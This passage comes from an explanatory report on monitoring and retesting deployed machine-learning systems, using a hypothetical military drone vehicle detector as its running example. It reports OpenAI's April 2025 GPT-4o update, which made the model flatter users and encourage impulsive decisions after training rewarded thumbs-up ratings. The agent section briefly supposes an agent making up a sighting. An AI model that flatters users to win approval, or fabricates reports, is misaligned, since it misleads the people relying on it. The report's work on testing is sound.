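where |W| is the number of results in the window and δ sets how readily the alarm goes off. The quantity m depends on the lengths of the two parts and is small if either is short, so a short run of errors has to be very bad to count. After an alarm, ADWIN drops the older results, and the window grows again while conditions stay stable.

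*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) compared ten such detectors on 16 data streams. ADWIN caught the most real changes and was among the fastest, but was also among the more prone to false alarms. DDM raised fewer false alarms but reacted more slowly. No detector was best on every measure, and they generally did worse when the change was gradual. All ten ran on default settings, so tuning might change the ranking.

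Results also depended heavily on the model whose errors the detector monitored. On one artificial stream, DDM with a simple probabilistic model raised a false alarm only about once in 238,000 examples, but it missed 70 per cent of the changes. With a type of decision tree, it missed 40 per cent and raised a false alarm about once in 1,400 examples. A published ranking of detectors is therefore a weak guide to which will work best on a particular system.

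A trial on the system's own records would be better, but usually nobody knows when real data drifted. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) gets round this by inserting four kinds of artificial drift into seven real streams, for example by swapping the labels of two classes. The owner of the vehicle finder could do much the same with an archive of labelled missions and count how many images pass before each detector reacts.

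### Comparing inputs when the answers are missing

Correct answers often come too late for any of these methods. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) reports that a bank may wait 30 to 180 days to learn whether a payment was fraudulent, and one to three years to learn whether a borrower repaid. The inputs are available immediately, so many monitoring tools compare recent inputs with earlier ones.

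The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares old and new data on a single number, such as the average brightness of a photograph. For every brightness level, it calculates the share of old photographs darker than that level and the share of new ones, then reports the largest gap. If 30 per cent of the old photographs and 50 per cent of the new ones are darker than some level, the gap is at least 0.2. With 1,000 photographs in each set, chance alone would produce a gap above about 0.06 less than one time in twenty.

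Maximum mean discrepancy compares whole images, or long lists of measurements taken from them, rather than brightness alone. It uses a formula that scores how similar any two images are. It adds the average similarity between pairs of old images to the average similarity between pairs of new ones, then subtracts twice the average similarity between old and new. If both sets come from the same source, the result is close to zero. To judge whether a larger result indicates drift, the tester repeatedly shuffles the old and new images together, splits them into two sets and recalculates, then compares the original result with the shuffled ones.

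Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old images from new. The tester trains it on half of the images and tests it on the rest, which are evenly divided between old and new. If nothing has changed, the classifier will be right about half the time. If it is right on 560 of 1,000 test images, chance is a very unlikely explanation. An analyst can also look at the images the classifier most confidently labels as new.

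Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, ran the best-known early comparison. They altered small images of handwritten digits and everyday objects in many ways, such as adding noise, rotating them or removing examples of one class, and counted how often each method noticed:

| Method | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
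| Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the model's own output scores | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy on compressed images | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Classifier for old versus new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The averages combine very different results for large and small changes. With 100 images, the tests on output scores detected 82 per cent of the large changes but 14 per cent of the small ones. The success of these tests is still convenient for owners, because a fielded model already produces the scores and the owner only has to store them.

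### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled data

The owner can try to estimate the system's current accuracy instead of checking whether the inputs have changed. If confidence scores are well calibrated, their average estimates accuracy, so a fall in the average from 0.9 to 0.8 suggests that accuracy has dropped by about 10 percentage points.

Many models are overconfident, but their accuracy can still be estimated by setting a threshold on their confidence scores. Suppose the detector is right on 900 of 1,000 labelled baseline images. The owner finds the score that exactly 900 of the 1,000 exceed, say 0.62. If only 780 of next month's 1,000 images score above 0.62, the estimated accuracy is 78 per cent. Scores that are all too high do not spoil the estimate, as long as a given score corresponds to the same chance of being right in both months.

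That condition can fail when the owner most needs the estimate. The Air Force target-recognition program stayed confident while it was mostly wrong, so its average score would have produced a high estimate of accuracy. Solozobov cites research that similarly found confidence can approximate accuracy without labels until severe drift breaks the calibration.

Two methods described earlier also work here without new labels. The owner can recalculate the expected score from the current share of hazy images, or watch for a rise in disagreement with another supplier's model.

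### Harmless changes and invisible ones

A change in the inputs does not always harm performance. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of household objects taken from one range of angles and tested it on ones taken from the opposite side. Their tests detected the change, but the classifier performed just as well. They also found a statistically significant difference between the official training and test images of a well-known collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, which made no practical difference.

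Such alarms become more common as the amount of data grows. With a million photographs in each set, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold falls from 0.06 to about 0.002, and two months of real photographs rarely differ by so little. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every such test gave a highly significant result, though none of the differences mattered in practice. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of the field, gives the same warning about methods that compare input data.

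The opposite failure, in which the tests miss a harmful change, is worse. Suppose the vehicle finder has been photographing 100 parked trucks each day. One night the opponent drives 50 of them away and leaves plywood copies in the same places. If the copies look identical from above, the photographs and the detector's scores stay the same. None of the tests in the last two sections detects the change, even though half of the detector's reports are now wrong.

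Solozobov confirmed this on 1.37 million loans made over 11 years. When he changed only the outcomes and left the borrowers' data alone, none of his label-free measures moved. That result was guaranteed, because none of the measures used the outcomes, but it shows that steady measures do not rule out a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. A more sophisticated test on the same inputs would not detect such a change either.

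Comparing inputs is still worthwhile because it is fast, takes few resources and can show the owner which inputs to label on a small budget. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the images that the old-versus-new classifier scores as most likely to be new, then checking the model on those. In their experiments, this meant labelling between 0.1% and 1% of the images. The most unusual images may be harder than typical ones, so the check can overstate the drop in the model's performance, but it distinguishes a harmless change, such as a field of yellow flowers, from a harmful one, such as a new camouflage net.

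### Tracking the error rate directly

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, propose ignoring the inputs and testing for harm itself. The owner first chooses a tolerance, the increase in error that is too small to matter. From labelled baseline data, the owner calculates an upper bound on the original error rate. As labels arrive from the field, the owner keeps updating a lower bound on the average error rate since fielding. The alarm goes off when

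lower bound on field error > upper bound on baseline error + tolerance.

For example, suppose the vehicle finder made errors on 10 per cent of 1,000 baseline images. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, a baseline of that size put the upper bound about 2.5 points above the measured rate, so here it would be about 12.5 per cent. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm goes off once the owner can be confident that the field error exceeds 17.5 per cent. A rise to 15 per cent will probably never trigger it, because the owner has already accepted an increase of that size.

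Podkopaev and Ramdas fed corrupted images of digits to a network trained on clean ones. Of the three corruptions they show, only shifting the digits horizontally or vertically consistently raised the error rate by more than the tolerance, although it would probably trouble people the least. With small photographs of objects, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog was consistently harmful. A test for any change in the pixels could correctly have raised an alarm for all of these corruptions.

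The bounds also have to remain valid however often the owner checks them. An ordinary statistical test with a 10 per cent false-alarm rate assumes one look at a sample of fixed size, so repeating it after every new batch raises the chance of a false alarm. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulation, the false-alarm rate of such a test stayed within 10 per cent when they checked once, but quickly exceeded it when they checked continuously. Their method limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

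Averaging over the whole period since fielding can delay the detection of a later change. Suppose the detector runs for 50 weeks at 10 per cent and then jumps to 30 per cent. Its average since fielding takes another 30 weeks to reach 17.5 per cent, even with correct labels and no random variation. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every point in time and responding to the first one that raises an alarm. This weakens the guarantee, because false alarms will eventually occur, though the average time before one has a known minimum. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a related scheme whose expected detection delay shrinks as the harm grows.

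This approach answers the objection about harmless changes, and it would catch the plywood trucks if somebody labelled them correctly. It still needs labels, although they can arrive late or cover only some of the images.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) supplements a small set of labels by having another model label the rest of the data, then correcting for that model's mistakes. Suppose a larger model labels 1,500 mission images, and the vehicle finder disagrees with those labels on 18 per cent of them. On 100 other images, labelled by both the larger model and an analyst, the vehicle finder disagrees with the larger model on 16 per cent and with the analyst on 20 per cent. The larger model's labels therefore understate the error rate by about 4 percentage points, and adding these to the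 18 per cent gives a corrected estimate of 22 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on images with steadily increasing noise, with one true label and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The error passed the acceptable limit at step 600. Their method raised the alarm at about step 760 and a monitor using only the true labels at about step 800, while a monitor using no labels never raised it during the test. In a second experiment, on a language model answering questions, their method cut the delay between passing the limit and the alarm from about 250 steps to 220. The saving is modest, and the method still needs a small, steady supply of correct answers. Using a better labelling model helped more. In the same task, the alarm came at about step 509 with a small open model and step 450 with GPT-4.1.

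### Probes, audits and operators' reports

The owner of a fielded system can detect changes in the system itself by rerunning a fixed set of probe inputs. For example, the owner might store 300 photographs with the boxes the detector drew at acceptance, run them again every night and compare the results. A frozen detector on the same hardware should normally draw the same boxes, so any difference is worth investigating. If an unannounced update alters the output on 1 per cent of such images, 300 probes have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one affected image.

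A language model can give different answers to the same probe, so its owner should first send each probe several times to learn how much the answers normally differ. The set of probes also needs variety, which the ChatGPT test lacked because it used only prime numbers. Probes that the supplier can see may end up in its training data, so it is sensible to keep some back.

Stored probes bypass the camera and the outside world, so the system will pass the nightly check even when snow covers the fields or mud covers the lens. A crew could extend the check to the camera by photographing a marked panel at the airfield before each flight. Someone still has to examine real missions to detect changes beyond the airfield.

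In an audit, people label a random sample of what the system processed. The sample must include images on which the detector reported nothing, or the audit will never find a missed vehicle. Finding missed vehicles this way takes a lot of labeling. In the earlier test of 10,000 tiles, the detector reported nothing on 9,800, and only 20 of those contained a vehicle. An auditor who checked 500 of the 9,800 at random would expect to find about one tile with a missed vehicle.

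The auditor can find more missed vehicles by concentrating on tiles that scored just below the threshold. If 15 of the 20 missed vehicles were among the 500 highest-scoring tiles below the threshold, the auditor would find 15 instead of one with the same amount of work. The auditor still needs a smaller random sample of the remaining tiles, because the detector may score a truck under a new net near zero. To calculate the overall miss rate, the auditor has to weight each sample by the number of tiles it represents.

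Operators notice some problems before they appear in any statistic. Analysts already reject false boxes as part of their work, so recording the share they reject takes almost no extra effort. Solozobov lists rejection rates and the volume of manual review among the signals available without labels, and notes that gradual drift can stay within the normal range of these signals. Rejection rates are also a poor measure of missed vehicles, because an analyst who sees only the detector's boxes has nothing to reject when it misses one. A falling rejection rate may mean that the detector has improved or that the analysts have stopped looking closely. Slipping a few known false boxes into their work would help distinguish these explanations.

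Even a simple count of outputs is useful, as it was at the Mayo Clinic.

### Monitoring in combat

Richard and colleagues describe military command and control as a setting with incomplete information, manipulation by the adversary and immediate consequences. All three make monitoring harder than in a bank or a hospital, where people usually find out eventually whether an output was correct.

On a battlefield, the correct answer may never be known. A person can label what a photograph appears to show, but may not know whether a truck was plywood until someone reaches the site, and an air strike can destroy the evidence. If a unit obtains confirmed answers for only ten images a week, the three-standard-error limit on the weekly error rate is about 38 per cent for a detector with a 10 per cent baseline error. A rise to 15 per cent would be very hard to detect against that limit. Even a cumulative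 sum would need many weeks to detect it, during which the opponent could change its camouflage again.

Broken links delay the data and can also bias it. Suppose seven flights in ten return their photographs, and the error rate on those flights is 10 per cent. Jamming or enemy fire stops the other three from sending theirs, and the error rate on those is 40 per cent. The records show 10 per cent when the true figure is 19. The missing flights are likely to be those over the best-defended areas, where the opponent has probably also worked hardest at hiding. The owner should therefore track how many flights sent nothing back, and treat a rise in that number as a warning in itself.

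A drone can send the number of bounding boxes in each of 20 score ranges instead of full photographs. These counts fit into about a hundred bytes, so they can get through a link that could not carry a single image. They are enough for a Kolmogorov–Smirnov-style comparison with the baseline, but not for an audit.

Secrecy restricts who can examine the data that does arrive. If mission images are classified, the labellers need clearances, and the developer's engineers may not be allowed to see the failures they are supposed to fix. A unit could run the comparisons on its own network and release only the error rates. But the detector's error rates against each type of net would be valuable to the opponent, so they may have to stay classified too.

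Since confirmation may take weeks, the owner needs to decide in advance what operators should do after an unconfirmed alarm. If the vehicle finder's scores change suddenly, for example, analysts might search the full photographs themselves for the next three days and send 100 of them for urgent labelling. A false alarm would then slow the work somewhat, but that is much less harmful than discovering new camouflage only after trucks have got through.

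## Testing again after an update

Suppose the urgent labels confirm the alarm, and the vehicle finder is missing trucks under a new kind of net. It can be retrained on photographs of the net, but *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, a review of how hospitals maintain their models, warns that any update may make performance worse. The review adds that most updates to clinical prediction models have been one-off repairs rather than part of a regular process.

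### Retrain, restrict or leave alone

The right response depends on where the fault lies and whether anyone can recognise the conditions that cause it.

| What the owner finds | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| The photographs have changed, but the error rate is still acceptable | Leave the model alone and keep monitoring |
| The fault lies outside the model, such as a dirty lens or a wrong file format | Repair that part |
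| The model fails in a condition that crews can recognise, such as fog | Restrict its use now, and retrain if the condition is common |
| The model fails on something new, and labelled examples are available | Retrain |
| The photographs don't contain the answer, as with perfect decoys | Restrict its use or add another sensor |

Restricting use is the fastest response because it needs only an order to the crews. But it works only when analysts can tell that the restriction applies. They can see fog and search the photograph by hand, but they can't follow an order to distrust the detector whenever a net is hiding a truck, because they don't know when that is happening. Restriction can also make the results worse, for example if the detector finds 60 per cent of vehicles in fog and analysts working alone would find only 50 per cent in the time they have.

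### The update cycle

An update starts with a trigger, such as an error rate above an agreed limit. Owners of products built on commercial language models can't always choose when to update, because vendors retire old versions on published schedules, as Xu and Wu (2026) point out in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends pinning a fixed version where the vendor offers one, so that the owner can at least test the next version before moving to it.

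The owner of the vehicle finder then collects and labels photographs of the new net and sets some whole flights aside for testing before the developer sees them. The developer retrains the model on old and new photographs, because a model trained only on the new ones may get worse at finding trucks in the open.

The next step is a regression test, which checks whether anything that used to work has stopped working. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of cases that represent the main tasks and past failures. The owner runs it after any change to the model version, the prompt or the way the system retrieves documents, and after major changes to the documents themselves. With a language model, testers look for new factual errors, weaker refusals or leaks of private data rather than checking that the text matches earlier outputs exactly.

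A new version that passes can run in shadow, which means it processes live mission photographs alongside the old version while analysts see only the old version's boxes. A person labels the photographs on which the two versions disagree. This tests the new version under real conditions at little risk, but it can't show how analysts will react to the new boxes.

In a staged release, one crew uses the new version first, then a few more, then everyone. A fault that affects 1 per cent of photographs will probably appear in the first crew's first few hundred photographs, but somebody has to recognise it. If they do, the owner rolls back to the old version, which is quick only if the old model and its settings are still available and someone has practised the switch.

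### Fixed 600, broke 400

Suppose the old detector gets 9,000 of 10,000 test images right and the retrained one gets 9,200. Comparing them image by image gives more detail:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 8,600 | 400 | 9,000 |
| **Old version wrong** | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| **Total** | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

The update corrected errors on 600 images and introduced errors on 400 others, so half of the new version's errors are new. Analysts who had learned to double-check the old detector under trees may not check the places where the new one fails. The new errors may also matter more than the corrected ones, for instance if they are on images of missile launchers and the corrected ones were on images of vans.

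Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call the broken images negative flips and measure them as a share of all the images tested, which is 4 per cent here. They trained the same image classifier twice on the same data, changing only the random starting values. Both versions were right 78.3 per cent of the time, but they differed on 10.4 per cent of the images. If half of those differences are negative flips, replacing one version with the other breaks 5.2 per cent of the images without improving accuracy. Even replacing AlexNet, an early network, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 broke about 3 per cent.

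Training can reduce negative flips. Yan and colleagues penalised a new model when its outputs differed from the old model's, with extra weight on images that the old model had classified correctly. Negative flips fell from 6.44 to 2.35 per cent, while the overall error rate rose only from 30.29 to 30.47 per cent. Averaging the outputs of several models, for both the old and the new version, cut negative flips to 1.70 per cent and reduced the error rate. But this required 187 million parameters instead of 12 million, which might not fit on a drone's computer.

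An update can also weaken a model's resistance to deliberate manipulation. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes "robustness negative flips", where an update removes the robustness a model had on an input. The vehicle finder's regression test therefore needs camouflaged and doctored images as well as ordinary ones.

Counting flips also makes it easier to judge whether the average has really improved. With 1,000 flips, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about √1,000, or 32, between the numbers of fixed and broken images, far less than the observed 200. A test of 500 images with the same proportions would show 30 fixed and 20 broken. Chance typically produces a difference of about 7 in a test that size, so the owner couldn't be confident that a difference of 10 reflected any improvement. It makes sense to set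 a minimum average score and also a maximum number of broken images for each important type of vehicle.

Rolling back an update also causes flips. Returning to the old detector would correct the results for the 400 images that the update broke, but the 600 that it fixed would be wrong again. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), a study of language models that judge search results, likewise found that reversing a successful upgrade can break many more answers than the upgrade did.

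### Negative flips in language models

Because a language model's answers vary between attempts, Xu and Wu asked each of three OpenAI models the same 900 questions 50 times. They called a change reliable if it was statistically significant and the share of correct answers had moved by at least 20 percentage points.

| Upgrade | Type of question | Change in average score (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
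|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

When Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels at random, their procedure found almost no reliable changes, so chance is unlikely to explain the changes found with the real labels. But they deliberately chose question sets on which the models were often inconsistent. There would probably be fewer changes in a product that mostly uses the model for easy questions.

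The 3.9-point loss in following instructions shrank to 0.04 points under a marking scheme that tolerated small differences in format. As with GPT-4's code in 2023, the loss mattered mainly to programs that expect an exact format.

Xu and Wu also checked what a tester would have concluded from one answer per question. Across all their comparisons, including a direct move from GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol, 175 answers went from right to wrong. Only 87 of these were on questions where the new model was reliably worse, and 8 were on questions where it was reliably better. The tester would also have missed more than half of the 202 reliable regressions. Few owners will run every question 50 times, but they can repeat the ones that matter most. A frozen detector that always draws the same boxes on a given image needs only one run per image.

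An update can raise a model's overall score while making it worse in some subjects. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared two pairs of small open models on 2,000 questions, each asked ten times. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher overall than Llama 3 but did worse in physics. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 but did worse in law. The evidence of deterioration is weaker for Qwen, because randomly swapping the version labels could produce as many apparent losses.

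In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) looked for signs that predict which answers an update will break. They studied five updates of small open models on six sets of tasks, and no single sign worked in every case. The share of previously correct answers that broke ranged from 2.6 per cent on simple arithmetic problems to 55.2 per cent on harder mathematics. The update that broke 55.2 per cent still raised the average score on those harder problems. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest-looking 10 per cent of inputs back to the old model. Accuracy fell by 0.3 points in one trial, stayed the same in another and rose by 1.8 points in a third, so this method does not replace a regression test.

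### How a test set wears out

Each cycle also makes the test set somewhat less useful, because repeated scores let the developer fit the model to those particular images. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) demonstrated this with an analyst who used withheld data to choose which variables to include in a classifier, then tested the classifier on the same data and got a misleadingly high score. The paper proposes reporting results from the training data unless the withheld data give a clearly different result, and adding random noise to anything revealed about the withheld data.

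The safest alternative is a fresh test set for every version. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the total number of test images this requires as

T ln(2T/δ) / (2ε<sup>2</sup>)

where T is the number of versions, ε the largest acceptable error in a score, and δ the chance that any of the scores is further out than that. For 12 monthly versions, a margin of 2 percentage points and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the owner needs about 92,600 labelled images. If the developer had built all 12 versions before seeing any score, they could share one set of about 7,700.

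The tester also needs fewer images if the developer learns less from each round. If the tester announces only "pass" or "fail", there are at most 4,095 possible versions the developer could submit across the 12 rounds (1 + 2 + 4 and so on, up to 2,048). A single test set needs about 15,000 images to cover them all.

These figures allow for the worst case, but reusing a test set often does little damage. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) discusses new test sets that researchers built for two famous image collections the field had reused for years. Models generally scored lower on the new images, but those that had done better on the old set also did better on the new one, so there was little sign of overfitting. But a supplier whose contract depends on one test set has a stronger incentive to overfit to it. *Recommendations for the creation of benchmark datasets for reproducible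 artificial intelligence* cites similarly reassuring evidence from machine-learning competitions, but still advises limiting the number of runs, withholding the data and choosing cases at random each time.

*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, suggests keeping several test sets and demoting each one to a validation set after use. Scores from different sets are hard to compare. Suppose the old detector scored 90 per cent on last year's images and the retrained one scores 87 on this year's. To find out whether the detector has got worse, the owner runs the old one on this year's images, and it scores 84. The retrained version is therefore 3 points better, and the new images are about 6 points harder.

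Old systems that are run on new tests in this way serve as what test designers call anchors. Individual questions or images that appear in both tests can also be anchors. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) recommends choosing anchor systems from across the range of scores and from different model families. It examined seven AI systems with results on two versions of METR's Time Horizon, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete. A twofold difference between systems on one version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold difference on the other, so joining the two sets of scores without adjustment would distort the trend.

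Anchor images can become unreliable. If a developer obtains them, the new version will do well on them, and the rest of the test will look too hard by comparison. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) gives more weight to anchors with more responses and removes those whose statistical estimates have not stabilized. The owner of the vehicle finder could also withhold the anchors from the developer and replace a few each year.

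### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests the company ran before releasing the update. They included automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users, conversations with expert staff, and an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The automated results generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the update. OpenAI launched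 it although some of the experts thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off" and none of the release tests specifically measured sycophancy.

The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and OpenAI also used thumbs-up ratings to judge the A/B test. If people like flattery, that test was almost bound to favour a model that had learned to flatter them. A test needs at least one measure that the developer didn't also use in training.

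OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. It then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the A/B results are good. It also planned to offer an optional early trial of some updates and to announce small updates more clearly.

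### Claude in 2025 and 2026

Three faults in the software that runs Anthropic's Claude models made them perform worse in August and September 2025. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that, from 5 August, one fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8 per cent of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work between servers increased the share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour two days later. About 30 per cent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

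A separate faulty setting sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The remaining fault came from an attempted repair, in which engineers improved the code that chooses each next word and removed an older workaround they thought was no longer necessary. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug, which could make the system discard the most probable word.

Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and released changes to small groups first. The benchmarks missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Each fault had different symptoms on different hardware, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Checking the model files would not have helped, because the faults were in the software around them. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests, added a check for unexpected characters,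 and said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

Claude Code had further trouble in 2026, again without a fault in the underlying model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes:

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, to save time | 4 March | 7 April | Users found the tool less intelligent |
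| Deletion of old reasoning after an hour's inactivity | 26 March | 10 April | A bug repeated the deletion at every turn, making the tool forgetful |
| An instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April | 20 April | Scores fell by 3 per cent on one coding evaluation |

The instruction had passed several weeks of internal tests, and Anthropic found the 3 per cent drop only when it ran a broader set of tests. The deletion bug had passed code reviews and automated tests, but it appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and another experiment hid it from most staff. Users' records revealed more than these checks did. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, an outside user, analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing code to editing first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in her audit, but the symptoms they describe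 largely match.

Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and to remove lines one at a time to measure their effect. It will also add a waiting period for changes that might reduce quality, and release them gradually. More of its staff will use the public version.

### How much retesting a change deserves

A two-sentence instruction and a routine server change both did measurable harm, so the size of an edit is a poor guide to how much testing it needs. It is more useful to ask which part of the earlier evidence the change undermines. For the vehicle finder, a reasonable minimum might be:

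| Change | Retest |
|---|---|
| A different score threshold | Recalculate precision and recall from stored outputs, and check the analysts' workload |
| A new chip or a compressed model | Run the same photographs on both versions and compare the boxes |
| A new camera | Photograph the same scenes with both cameras, then test across the whole envelope |
| A retrained model | Full regression test, new independent images and shadow running |
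| A new region or a new use | All of the tests for a retrained model, plus an operational test with an ordinary crew |

The owner should test more if a failure could kill someone, and less if an analyst would easily catch it. But a full retest might take six weeks, while the opponent changes its camouflage nets every month, so the owner would always be fielding a detector trained for nets the opponent had already replaced.

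### Approving updates in advance

Medical regulators face a similar conflict, which *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* calls the "update problem". A regulator can approve only the version it examined, which blocks improvements, or approve a system that may change, which exposes patients to risks that develop later.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a compromise called a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits the plan along with the device, and the FDA reviews both together. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each one. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a non-binding guide that the FDA reissued in 2025, recommends three parts:

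- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for managing data, retraining the model, evaluating its performance and releasing the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks

The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that the manufacturer must carry out the changes exactly as the plan prescribes, and that any change outside the plan still requires a new submission. Changes must stay within the device's intended use. According to Healthcare Dive, the FDA has already authorised plans under all three of its main routes to market.

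The plan's weakness is that a company has to write it before knowing what will go wrong. *The lucent yet opaque challenge of regulating artificial intelligence in radiology* suggests that companies may write vague plans, or no plan at all if writing one is too much work. The FDA tries to prevent vague plans by recommending that each cover a limited number of specific changes, as Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change*.

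Researchers have also looked for update methods that are safe by design. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* describes two procedures that continually adjust a model while guaranteeing that it performs at most a set margin worse than the original. Both came from a project involving FDA scientists, and both outperformed the fixed model in a study predicting chronic lung disease. But a guarantee about overall performance allows negative flips, so some patients could get worse predictions than before.

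### Should weapons have such plans?

The main argument for using the same approach with weapons is speed. May Casterline, who co-chaired the National Academies study for the Air Force, told Federal News Network that retraining should keep pace with changes on the ground, and that testing at fixed milestones can't keep up. Refusing updates is also risky, because a frozen detector that misses every truck under a new net may leave soldiers exposed. A plan would also set the pass mark before a commander is pressing for a release. The Department of Defense guidebook already supports "continuous validation" of fielded learning systems, and a plan could specify what that validation must include.

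However, a medical manufacturer can often predict its next change, such as support for another scanner, whereas an army can't list nets that its opponent hasn't invented. A plan broad enough to cover them all would allow almost any change. The army also has worse data. Casterline pointed out that forces in the field can't easily send data to a central site as companies do, and that they need models of rare events that commercial suppliers won't provide. An opponent may also plant misleading examples in the data used for retraining. If an updated system causes a strike on the wrong target, restoring the old software can't undo the strike.

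These objections are much weaker for the vehicle finder, whose boxes go to an analyst, than for a weapon that attacks what it detects. A workable plan for the vehicle finder might allow the developer to add photographs of new weather and new nets, but not to change the camera or the types of vehicle. Each update would have to find at least 90 per cent of vehicles in every condition already approved, and miss no more than 1 per cent of those the old version found. Military testers, rather than the developer, would hold the test images, and every drone would also carry the previous version. Any retraining of a weapon that selects its own targets could change what it attacks, so each new version should go back for full approval.

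## Agents that keep memory and models that recognise tests

Sending every new version back for approval protects the owner only if the system stays the same between releases, and AI agents can change during that time. An agent is a model that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as querying a database, reading the result and deciding what to query next. The software around the model runs this loop, gives the model its tools and often keeps a memory of earlier work. The Pentagon wants to use such agents for battle management under a program called Agent Network.

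Suppose the owner of the vehicle finder adds an agent. It receives boxes from several drones, decides which drone should take a closer look, keeps notes on each vehicle and writes an hourly summary for the analyst.

### Judging a run instead of an answer

Testers can judge the vehicle finder one photograph at a time, but the agent can give a correct summary after a bad run. It might correctly report three trucks after sending a drone over an air-defence battery to count them, or after making up a sighting that happened to be true. Richard and colleagues therefore treat the whole sequence of actions, which they call a trajectory, as the thing to test. Testers who grade only the final answer miss wrong tools, steps in the wrong order and irreversible side effects.

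Long sequences also give errors more chances to occur. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the steps are independent, the chance of getting through 50 steps without an error is

0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.61, or 61 per cent.

Real steps aren't independent, because each one starts from the results of those before it. The agent may notice an error and repair it, or an early mistake may make later ones more likely. Errors may also cluster in a few hard tasks. The result changes a great deal under different invented assumptions:

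| Assumption | Chance that a 50-step run succeeds |
|---|---|
| Every step succeeds 99% of the time, independently | 61% |
| The same, but the agent repairs half of its errors | 78% |
| Nine tasks in ten are easy (99.9% per step) and one is hard (90.9%) | 86% |
| The rate is 99% for 25 steps, then slips to 97% | 36% |

The average success rate per step is still 99 per cent with the mixture of easy and hard tasks. Testers who have measured only single steps therefore can't work out how often whole runs succeed, and have to run whole tasks to find out.

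One run per task isn't enough either, because an agent can behave differently each time it gets the same input. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks. It may complete the same 60 every time, or it may have a 60 per cent chance of completing each task. If testers run every task three times, the consistent agent will complete 60 tasks on all three attempts, while the erratic one will complete about 22 on all three. A commander who needs to rely on the agent would much prefer the consistent one, but testers can't distinguish the two from a single round of tests.

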